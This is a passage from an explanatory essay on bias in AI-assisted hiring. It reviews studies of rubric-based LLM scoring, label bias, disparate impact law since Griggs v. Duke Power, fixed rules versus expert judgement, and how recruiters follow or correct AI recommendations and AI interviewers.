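Better instructions helped GPT-4 use the rating scale. On 198 résumés chosen for large disagreements, it originally matched the human score for certifications 34 times. When the prompt divided the task into steps and included an example of a human rating, it matched 122 times. For work experience, matches rose only from 65 to 68. Certifications are much easier to score consistently once someone has explained what a 3 means, but assessing the relevance of past jobs still requires judgement.

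*FAIRE* reported larger racial gaps on subjective criteria, which is consistent with the ambiguity argument. But this is stronger evidence about which criteria to choose than about the benefit of splitting up a verdict.

#### Accuracy and the order of the items

Separate scores are not always more accurate than an overall one. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five models with human graders on three collections of student essays, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for chance agreement. With detailed instructions, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on the collection where it gave one overall score. It reached at most 0.41 where it scored three traits and at most 0.32 where it scored six. The essays and graders also differed between the collections, so the number of scores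 may not explain the difference.

More detailed descriptions of the criteria raised agreement on the overall score from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered it for this model on the separate traits. An employer therefore can't assume that a longer rubric is better. Kucia and colleagues also found that models often marked grammar and similar traits more harshly than humans did. Some of these essays were by English learners, and a criterion such as "written communication" could disadvantage similar applicants if a model grades it the same way.

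The order of the criteria in a rubric can also change the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models judge texts such as stories and news summaries. When the models scored several criteria in one request, the researchers moved each criterion to every position in the list. Position had a statistically significant effect on scores in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap in score between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and collection of texts, and the largest gap was 0.80.

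The models also tended to choose score descriptions by their position in the list, with some preferring the first and others the last. Replacing the five-point scale with a yes-or-no choice didn't remove this preference, and made it stronger in most of the models. Changing the order of the descriptions changed which of four texts ranked first in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

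The order of the criteria can decide who gets an interview for a reason unrelated to the job, although this isn't discrimination if every applicant faces the same order. The effect of order also makes small gaps between groups harder to interpret. The researchers found that averaging the scores from a few random orders removed much of the error for the models that needed it. An employer could also ask about each criterion in a separate request, so there is no list to reorder. The study didn't cover applicants or the strongest commercial models, so the effect in hiring may be larger or smaller.

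Scoring each criterion separately has a clear advantage over giving one overall score based on a list of criteria, because the same weights apply to everyone and an auditor can see which criterion produced a gap between groups. Whether it reduces the gap depends on the criteria, since some may still require an impression of the person.

### A rubric with 396 items

The most thorough test of a detailed rubric is in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which used 1,112 applications to a large American master's programme in public policy. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, short essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored every applicant from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17.

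Researchers studying label bias need to know how biased the labels are, which is normally impossible. Isley and colleagues therefore treated the officers' scores as correct and added a known amount of bias. They raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's score by a random amount with the same average. They trained models to predict the altered scores for values of b from 0 to 2.5, then checked whom the models would have admitted.

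#### How a model inherits the prejudice

The first models used ordinary embeddings. Software converted each application, without the applicant's stated gender, into about 1,000 numbers, and a regression learned how much weight to give each. The researchers then produced a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and other signs of gender, such as membership of a fraternity. They defined bias as the average predicted score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

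Suppose the embedding implies a probability π that the applicant is a man. If he is a man, the altered score contains an average bonus of b, and if she is a woman, an average penalty of b. The model's best guess of this adjustment is:

b × π − b × (1 − π) = b × (2π − 1)

Changing the application from female to male raises π and therefore raises the predicted score. The inherited bias is:

inherited bias = baseline bias + 2b × (average π for male versions − average π for female versions)

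The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the unaltered scores. The difference in brackets measures how strongly the embedding encodes gender, from 0 if changing the signs of gender has no effect on π to 1 if it changes π from certainly female to certainly male. Isley and colleagues estimated this difference at 0.912 and the baseline at −0.67. For b = 1, the bias in favour of men is:

−0.67 + 2 × 1 × 0.912 = about 1.15 points

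That is about a sixth of the range in which most applicants scored. Although the model had no field for gender, it recovered nearly all of the prejudice from the text. In a revised version of the paper, Isley and colleagues give a baseline of −0.64, with a margin of error of 0.56, and a difference of 0.91, which would make the result 1.18.

The negative baseline means that the model slightly favoured women before anyone altered the scores. This apparently did not come from prejudiced officers, since it vanished when the researchers added more information about applicants' qualifications. They attribute it to embeddings missing some relevant qualifications, which leads the model to use gender as a stand-in. For instance, if women more often had public-service experience that the embedding failed to capture, the model could reward signs of being a woman instead. The researchers also suggest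 in the revised paper that missing information of this kind could explain why Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's".

#### Redaction compared with the rubric

Isley and colleagues next removed the signs of gender from the applications before creating the embeddings. A separate model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.2%, compared with 99.6% without redaction. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing would score 50%. Gaebler and colleagues found a similar problem in teaching applications, where removing names, titles, pronouns and colleges barely reduced a model's ability to predict race and gender.

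Redacting the signs of gender makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so a test that swaps those signs will show no bias. But a model trained on prejudiced scores can still learn to associate certain subjects, jobs or phrases with lower marks, and penalise women whose applications include them.

For the alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that officers consider relevant:

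- 335 measures of academic performance, such as grades in particular courses
- 39 measures of the recommendation letters
- 14 measures of essay quality
- 8 measures of work history

Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each item. The researchers then used a regression to estimate from the altered scores how much each item should count. They compared the methods by admitting the top 20% of applicants under each. They also tried averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application.

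| Basis of the prediction | Bias when only signs of gender change | Class admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Grew with b | Almost no women at b = 2.5, and weaker as b grew |
| Redacted embeddings | None, by design | Less gender-balanced and weaker than with the rubric |
| Average of male and female versions | None, by design | Substantially fewer women and weaker than with the rubric |
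| Rubric | Almost none | Most gender-balanced and strongest at every value of b |

Averaging failed because it removed women's small advantage in the baseline as if it were an error. That advantage had compensated for missing information about their qualifications, so removing it penalised them. Combining the rubric with the embeddings was also worse than using the rubric alone. The combined model predicted the altered scores more accurately but the officers' original scores less accurately, because the extra information helped it reproduce the prejudice.

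The rubric's scores could have changed with the pronouns, because the GPT-5 models scored the male and female versions separately and the items for essays and letters require judgement. Gaps on individual items might have cancelled out in the total, but this is unlikely to explain the near-zero bias at every value of b, since the weights changed each time.

#### How far the result extends to hiring

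The injected prejudice was unusually simple because every man gained and every woman lost the same amount on average, whatever their qualifications. A real recruiter may discount only women's technical experience, or only the careers of mothers, and a regression could then give the corresponding rubric items too little weight. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that prejudiced labels can distort a rubric's weights in this way, although the proportion of women admitted stayed stable in their test. Prejudice can also enter before anyone scores the application, if recommenders praise men and women differently in their letters.

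The comparison also favoured the rubric, because the admissions staff who helped to design it belong to the same programme as the officers whose scores served as the correct answer. The admitted class was also stronger on grades and on the GRE, a standardised test, but grades were already among the rubric's items. Some 85% of the items concerned academic performance, much of it from transcripts. Most employers have far less to work with, since a résumé contains little that is as detailed or as easy to check.

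Finally, the study compared the rubric with embeddings, not with a language model's overall verdict. If the researchers had asked GPT-5 to score each whole application from 4 to 20, its scores might also have changed little with gender. The study is strong evidence that relevant items protect a trained model from prejudice in its labels, but it does not measure how much a rubric reduces bias when an employer would otherwise ask a model for its overall opinion.

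### Extracting facts and applying a fixed rule

Fact extraction goes further than the admissions rubric because the employer sets the weights instead of learning them from past decisions, so the weights can't pick up label bias. The rule also gives a year of payroll work the same number of points whatever the applicant's name, which rules out the uneven weighting that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

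When profiles have standard fields, replacing a language model with a fixed rule may sacrifice little of the model's ability to consider the whole person. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, a simple weighted sum of the listed attributes explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. A more flexible statistical model, which allowed attributes to affect one another, explained 93%. An employer could therefore have written a rule that closely reproduced Gemini's judgements of these profiles without using names. Ordinary résumés vary much more, and a rule would probably reproduce less of a language model's or a good recruiter's judgement of them.

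The remaining risk is that the model extracts the wrong facts. In the study by Vaishampayan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo misread the job's requirements or matched them wrongly to the résumé in 35 instances, for example by treating a job that required a bachelor's degree as open to anyone who had finished high school. In five instances it ignored certificates because the applicant had listed them under another heading, such as education. These errors and the 31 unsupported inferences were a small part of the 2,944 ratings, but the researchers examined only large disagreements, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model.

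An employer can limit such errors by requiring the model to quote the line of the résumé that supports each fact, and to answer "not stated" when no line does. Ordinary software can check that the quotation appears in the résumé. A person still has to decide which job titles count as payroll work, preferably before any applications arrive.

Extraction errors count as disparate treatment only if they depend on who the applicant is. An auditor can test this directly by submitting each résumé under two names and comparing the extracted dates, titles and qualifications. The auditor can check any mismatch against the résumé to see which extraction is wrong, whereas a difference between two overall scores shows only that the model treated the applicants differently.

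None of these studies ran that test or compared all three designs on the same applications. The case for fact extraction therefore rests mainly on reasoning, with indirect support from the admissions rubric. That reasoning is strong for disparate treatment, since a rule that never receives a name, a photograph or an accent cannot use one. The rule can still produce disparate impact, because the required facts may be less common in one group.

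## Can verifiable criteria discriminate, and what do they leave out?

A verifiable criterion can have a disparate impact even when an employer checks everyone in the same way. For example, an employer can check school records to see whether someone finished high school. But if one group had worse schools, a smaller share of its members will have a diploma, and a rule that requires one will reject a larger share of them. Whether that is fair depends largely on whether the job requires what the diploma certifies.

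### The diploma at Duke Power

The US Supreme Court considered such a rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, the company's power station at Draper, North Carolina, had employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four other operating departments. When the company dropped that policy in 1965, it began to require a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work outside Labor. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have rejected about half of graduates.

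In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, an impact ratio of about 0.35 (0.12/0.34). In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants passed a set of tests that included the same two tests, a ratio of about 0.10.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had never shown that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. White employees hired before the requirement had kept doing satisfactory work and winning promotions without diplomas. In 1966 all 81 employees in the better-paid departments were white, according to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

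Under the Court's ruling, a test may produce unequal results, but it must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", and the employer has to show that it does. A hospital can require a nursing licence even if fewer people in one group hold one. The Justice Department now favours a narrower reading of Title VII, but employers still have a practical reason to ask whether a requirement predicts good work.

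### Filters for degrees and employment gaps

Many employers now have software apply such requirements. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. Of the employers whose software filtered or ranked applicants, 48% filtered out candidates for middle-skill jobs who had an employment gap of more than six months. The software can't identify the reason for a gap, such as recovering from a difficult pregnancy, looking after a sick relative or moving for a spouse's military posting. The survey did not measure how many women and men the filters rejected, but some of these reasons plainly affect women more.

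In the survey, 94% of employers said that their process at least sometimes rejected qualified people for middle-skill jobs because they did not match the exact criteria, and 88% said so for high-skill jobs. Among business leaders, 47% said that no more than half of their middle-skill hires met every requirement in the advertisement. Requirements accumulate because most employers reuse old advertisements with few changes. An earlier report from the same Harvard project found employers demanding four-year degrees for jobs that people without degrees were already doing, much as Duke Power had done with diplomas.

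To see how much the choice of criterion can matter, suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply for a payroll job, and that 70 of the women and 30 of the men have been out of work for more than six months. A filter for gaps passes 130 women (65%) and 170 men (85%):

0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76

This fails the four-fifths rule. Now suppose the employer drops the filter and has everyone work out the pay and deductions of five imaginary employees. Of the applicants without a gap, 70% pass. Of those with a gap, 60% pass, because some are out of practice. That makes 91 + 42 = 133 women (66.5%) and 119 + 18 = 137 men (68.5%):

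0.665 / 0.685 = 0.97

A gap now counts against an applicant only as far as it affects the work. The filter would have rejected 60 people who can do the calculations and passed 90 who can't. The example assumes that men and women with similar histories do equally well on the exercise. When groups have had unequal chances to learn a skill, a test of that skill can still produce a low ratio.

### Separating qualifications from names

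In this example the cause of the gap is known. An auditor of a real tool may see only that it scores men higher, and not whether the cause is their experience or their names. Name-swap audits, and the matched résumés of Keita and colleagues, hold qualifications equal, so they cannot reveal a gap that comes from differences in qualifications.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built a set of résumés to separate the two. They used a US census survey for the sex, race, age, education and home state of workers aged 18 to 44 in five occupations, so that these details go together as they do in the workforce. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey and drew names from national records to suit each person's sex, age and race. A program then turned the 60,884 profiles into résumés using fixed templates, and eight models or versions of models scored them from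 0 to 100 against a job description.

Yu and colleagues divided the average difference between men's and women's scores into three parts:

total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and home state. The effect through qualifications is the change in score if women had the education and experience typical of men but kept their own names and states. The effect through proxies is the change in score if only their names and states became typical of men. The result can depend on which change comes first, so the researchers averaged both orders. The direct effect is the remaining difference in score between women and men.

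For software developers scored by GPT-4o-mini, the parts were:

1.63 − 0.78 − 0.88 = −0.03

Men gained 1.63 points on a 100-point scale through their qualifications and lost about as much through the other two routes, so an auditor who compared average scores would have found no difference. The amounts are small, but they show that equal averages can conceal a preference.

The researchers ran 120 such analyses, covering sex and race, the five occupations, and résumés as text, images, and images with photographs. Qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect in 53. The gap arose through qualifications alone, the pattern an employer could most easily defend, in only six.

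The direct effects are harder to believe. The résumés without photographs never state the applicant's sex or race, and their text depends only on qualifications, name, state and age. Sex and race can therefore affect the score only through these, so the direct effect should be zero. The researchers nevertheless found a direct effect in 49 of 80 analyses without photographs, and concluded that the models had inferred the characteristic and used it. A more likely explanation is that their calculation used less detail than the résumés contained. It sorted first names into broad types, such as typically male, typically female and neutral, and education into three levels. Very few men have typically female names, so there was also little data for separating the effect of a name from the effect of sex. The division between proxies and direct effects is therefore unreliable, and some of the "direct"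 effect may come from education.

Photographs do introduce bias directly. InternVL2-8B, a small model that reads images, scored men 0.07 points higher than women as construction labourers when the résumés had no photographs, and 7.16 points higher when they had AI-generated portraits. An employer can avoid this by removing photographs.

Yu and colleagues treat a gap that comes from education or experience as potentially lawful, though they acknowledge that other classifications are possible. After *Griggs*, however, an employer needs evidence that what it calls a qualification predicts performance.

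### Expert judgement and fixed rules

A related question is whether a fixed rule uses the evidence as well as an expert does. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this question famous with a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the clinical method, a form of holistic judgement, as thinking informally about the facts, sometimes in discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a formula, or fixed rule, to the same facts.

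*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average in studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The advantage appears larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Fixed rules predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts' overall judgements did, even though the experts knew the jobs and had at least as much information.

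That percentage refers to the correlation between prediction and performance, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the chance that an applicant with an above-average prediction becomes an above-average employee is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation. If experts achieve 0.30, the chance is 60%. A rule that is 50% better achieves 0.45 and raises the chance to 65%. That gain is worth having across hundreds of hires, but the rule will still be wrong about many individuals.

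Experts lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. They may give great weight to past achievements for one applicant and little for the next. Researchers can fit a formula to an expert's past judgements, so that it applies the expert's average weights to everyone. Such formulas predict better than the experts they imitate, so the experts' departures from their usual weights are mostly mistakes. Kuncel and colleagues cite a review that found almost no useful insight in experts' judgements beyond what a formula captures. But a formula fitted to a prejudiced expert's judgements will also apply the prejudice consistently.

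These experts were all people. A language model may be more consistent, since a simple weighted sum closely reproduced Gemini's scores in the Malt experiment. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to replace a model's verdict with a rule than to replace a recruiter's. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that practitioners seldom replace even human judgement with fixed rules, despite the evidence for doing so.

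### Which criteria predict performance?

How well a fixed rule works depends on the facts it combines. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated how well common selection methods predict job performance. About 80% of the earlier studies had tested current employees who were hired by methods other than the one being studied. Employees' scores may vary less than applicants' scores, which can make a method look less predictive than it is. Earlier researchers had corrected for this with figures from studies of applicants, where the effect is often large. The effect is usually small among employees hired by other methods, so the corrections had inflated the results.

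The table shows the new correlations and the average gap between white and Black people's scores, both from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The gap is in standard deviations and is positive when white people scored higher. The last column converts the gap into an impact ratio, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that half of white applicants reach the pass mark.

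| Method | Correlation with performance | White–Black gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Scored questions about past experience | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| General ability test | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
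| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Ability tests once seemed to be among the best predictors of job performance, with a correlation of 0.51, so employers who wanted a more diverse workforce seemed to have to accept less accurate predictions. The new figures reduce that conflict. Structured interviews predict better than ability tests with a much smaller gap between groups, and integrity tests, which assess honesty and dependability, predict about as well as ability tests with hardly any gap. A later estimate puts the correlation for ability tests lower still, at 0.23. Critics reply that the new method corrects too little and ignores differences in job complexity, which would make ability tests look weaker than they are.

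Some of the trade-off between accuracy and balance remains. Work samples and tests of job knowledge still produce low ratios, even though they are the kind of job-related measure that *Griggs* encourages. The gaps might reflect unequal schooling and training, or flaws in the tests, and the averages aren't enough to tell which. Ratios also fall as selection gets stricter. If only 10% of white applicants pass, the ratio for structured interviews drops from 0.82 to 0.65. But accuracy and balance don't always conflict. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, the rubric produced the strongest and most gender-balanced class.

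Years of experience do badly on both counts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict a model to verifiable criteria, because dates of employment are among the easiest facts to check. A rule that gives a point for each year of payroll work would be transparent and consistent but probably a poor predictor. Having some experience rather than none may still matter a great deal, so a minimum is easier to defend than a point for every extra year.

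All these figures are averages, and the correlations vary between workplaces. For structured interviews, the correlation was above 0.18 in about nine workplaces out of ten, so an employer could get much less than the average of 0.42. "Performance" also often means a supervisor's rating, which can reflect the supervisor's prejudices.

### The case for holistic review

The clearest weakness of fixed rules is that they handle unusual careers badly. Fuller and colleagues give the example of a veteran who has the skills for a hard-to-fill job but lacks the civilian certificate that the software looks for. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, and pointed out that anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts make such exceptions too often, and on average their exceptions add almost nothing. A few of them could still be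 good, so the evidence supports keeping exceptions rare and recording the reasons for them, but not banning them.

An employer can turn many exceptions into criteria. It can accept military training as equivalent to a certificate, or let applicants show the skill in a work sample. If a recruiter finds a relevant fact that the rule leaves out, the employer can add it to the rule and rescore all applicants.

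Holistic review also lets a recruiter consider the circumstances behind an achievement. The French trial of anonymous résumés suggests that this can help disadvantaged applicants, though it measured who got interviews and jobs, not how well they did the job. A rule can also account for some circumstances. For example, an employer can ask all applicants to explain employment gaps and disregard those caused by illness or caring for a relative, or compare a salesperson's results with those of colleagues in the same territory. However, adding points for an applicant's race would be disparate treatment.

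No document proves that someone is reliable, tactful or calm under pressure. These qualities matter, but a general impression is a poor way to assess them. Unstructured interviews, which leave the interviewer free to form a general impression, correlate less than half as strongly with job performance as structured interviews do. Questionnaires about conscientiousness have a correlation of 0.21 with performance, or 0.25 when the questions are about behaviour at work, and there is almost no gap between the scores of Black and white people. Neither structured interviews nor questionnaires are fully verifiable, since someone has to judge each interview answer and applicants can flatter themselves in a questionnaire. But Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it, so an employer can have interviewers score each answer and then use a rule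 to combine the scores.

This defence of holistic review doesn't apply to a language model that reads only a résumé. An interviewer may notice how an applicant handles a difficult question, but the model can only infer composure from job titles and phrasing. Some questions, such as whether a small team will enjoy working with someone, may be impossible to score on any scale. Rivera found that recruiters favoured people like themselves when judging these same questions.

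## What happens when recruiters use these tools?

Most employers have a person review the software's recommendations before making a decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The recruiter is meant to notice when a tool favours the wrong people and overrule it. That works only if recruiters judge applicants independently of the tool, and in experiments people often don't.

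### Does a human reviewer correct the tool?

In a University of Washington experiment, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen candidates for 16 jobs, half of them high-status, such as construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants saw five men's résumés. Two were from white candidates, two were from similarly qualified candidates who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one was from a clearly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one race over the other.

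Participants first chose candidates without AI, then did three more rounds with recommendations that the researchers had scripted. Neutral recommendations included one candidate of each race. Severely biased ones included both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Moderately biased ones imitated the bias of the three embedding rankers that Wilson and Caliskan had audited, or reversed it. After exclusions, 1,526 decisions remained. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates.

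| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately against white | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely against white | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

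Without AI or with neutral AI, people showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. When it was severely biased, they favoured the recommended race about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them under some conditions.

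The experiment's design made it easy to follow the AI, because the four qualified résumés were about equally good and a sensible person might have used the recommendation to break a tie. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have rejected an obviously bad recommendation. But many applicants are almost tied near the cut-off of a real shortlist, and a biased tool could determine who gets through without any reviewer seeing a mistake.

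The participants were people paid to take part in research through the website Prolific. They were not professional recruiters, although Norton (2026) calls them recruiters in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Most had little or no hiring experience, and experience made no detectable difference to participants' choices.

The implicit association test is a reaction-time test that inspired the word-embedding association test, and some employers use it in bias training. Some participants took a version about race and social status before screening candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first chose candidates who defied stereotypes, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, about 13% more often. This is weak evidence that the test works as a safeguard, because none of the individual comparisons was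 statistically significant and the reported effect concerns which race people preferred for which jobs, not how closely they followed the AI.

Better tools may weaken human review. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a formal model to argue that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI system improves, so a person could do worse with a very good system than with a mediocre one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. That is a reason to offer a review, but it doesn't show that the reviewer catches errors.

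### When the scores are less biased than the reviewer

Following a tool can reduce discrimination if the reviewer is more biased than the tool. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested this with 507 people who worked in the American technology industry, 84% of whom had been involved in hiring. The participants rated real applicants for a web-developer job from 0 to 100, knowing that their ratings would help decide who advanced. Commercial AI software had already scored the applicants' written interview answers, and its scores did not differ significantly between men and women.

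Evaluators who saw names but no AI scores rated women 2.9 points lower than men. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, which suggests the evaluators were reacting to the applicants' sex. When evaluators saw both names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer significant. They had clearly used the scores, because their average rating fell from 73 to 56, toward the software's average of 31.

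The average gap may have shrunk by chance. Adjusted for applicants' characteristics, it was 3.0 points without the AI scores and 0.4 with them, but the 2.6-point drop has a margin of error of about four points. The evidence is stronger for the best-rated applicants, the ones an employer would interview. At the 90th percentile of ratings, women were 3.0 points behind men without the AI scores and 4.6 points ahead with them.

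Together, the two experiments suggest that reviewers reproduce much of any bias in a tool in their own decisions. Employers therefore can't rely on human review instead of testing the tool.

### Who finishes the application

A tool can also change who gets hired by changing who applies. In the same 2024 study, Avery and colleagues invited 726 people who had expressed interest in the web-developer job to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some that AI software would assess the answers and others that a hiring team would. The application was otherwise the same.

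When applicants expected a hiring team to evaluate them, 52% of women and 60% of men finished their applications. When they expected AI to evaluate them, 69% of women and 48% of men finished. Women's share of the completed applications was 22% with the hiring team and 29% with AI, although this difference could be due to chance. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI. This expectation could explain why more women finished when they expected AI, but it doesn't explain the drop among men.

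A later experiment did not find the same advantage. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They assigned applicants at random to one of three next steps:

- clicking a link to confirm their interest, which 85% did
- a live online interview with a person, which 68% completed
- a recorded interview, in which applicants answered set questions with no interviewer present, which 40% completed

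Recorded interviews put off strong applicants too. Among those whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% confirmed their interest by clicking the link, but only 44% completed a recorded interview. Women and men were equally likely to click the link, but women were five percentage points less likely to complete a recording. Applicants were told in advance whether AI or people would assess the recording, and the gender gap did not detectably differ between the two.

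The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Applicants wrote their answers in the first and spoke them in the second. Public opinion of AI may also have changed in between, since the first study took place in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. To find out why people dropped out, the researchers also showed job descriptions and invitations to 606 people with suitable skills. Those shown an invitation to a recorded interview thought more applicants had been invited and the process was less fair, and both beliefs predicted lower stated willingness to take part.

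Why applicants drop out remains mostly unexplained. In *Better Together* (2025), another set of field experiments on AI interviews, gender, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

### AI and recruiters scoring the same interviews

Avery and colleagues then had an AI and four professional recruiters score the 1,019 completed recordings in the 2026 study, using the same criteria. The AI was a commercial product that its developer had trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. It read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The researchers compared the shortlists each set of scores would have produced.

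Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander applicants made up about 32% of the people interviewed, 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. These figures imply that recruiters selected women at about 0.85 times the rate of men, while the AI selected men at about 0.64 times the rate of women. Only the AI's ratio is below 0.8, the level at which the four-fifths rule flags possible discrimination.

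But the rule can't show whose judgement was better, because the women may have given better answers. The researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the same difference in a recruiter's score. When both scores were used together, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction.

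This favours the AI, but less strongly than it may seem. The difference between the two scores was only marginally significant, and the AI score alone explained just 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone will do it well. The interview platform has many large customers, so some applicants may have been assessed by the same software elsewhere. Its scores would then partly predict its own later decisions.

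The recruiters' weakness seems to have been forming an overall impression early. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later one, while the AI's correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. Adding the later answers barely improved the recruiters' predictions but steadily improved the AI's. The recruiters made something close to a holistic judgement even though their form had a separate score for each question.

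### AI as the interviewer

AI can also conduct interviews while people make the hiring decisions. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. A voice agent interviewed the first group by phone, human recruiters interviewed the second using the same guide, and the third could choose between the two. For all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

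| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group was 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be employed a month after starting. The second gain came from more people being hired and turning up, since 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who accepted an offer and started, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, whether or not they started. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of hired workers did not decline.

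The AI interviews were more consistent. Half covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. This may have given recruiters more information, much as a structured interview does. Recruiters may also have been more generous to the AI's interviews, since they knew which ones it had conducted and gave them higher scores. But the two groups had similar retention, so it's unlikely that recruiters were hiring much weaker people as a result.

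The study's only evidence on sex discrimination is applicants' impressions. About 3% of survey respondents interviewed by AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by people. The second figure is based on 22 people, and only 14% of those invited completed the survey. The published results don't compare offer rates for men and women, so they can't show whether hiring decisions became fairer. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory role at the firm.

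When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, probably partly because it could interview them immediately. But in the group assigned to AI, about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and technical failures disrupted another 7%. An employer that offers no alternative could lose these applicants.

### An algorithm that overruled the screeners

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a tool with more power over who got an interview. A large company hiring software engineers had trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm overruled experienced résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases. Employees then interviewed the candidates without knowing whether the algorithm or a screener had selected them, and these interviews determined who received an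 offer.

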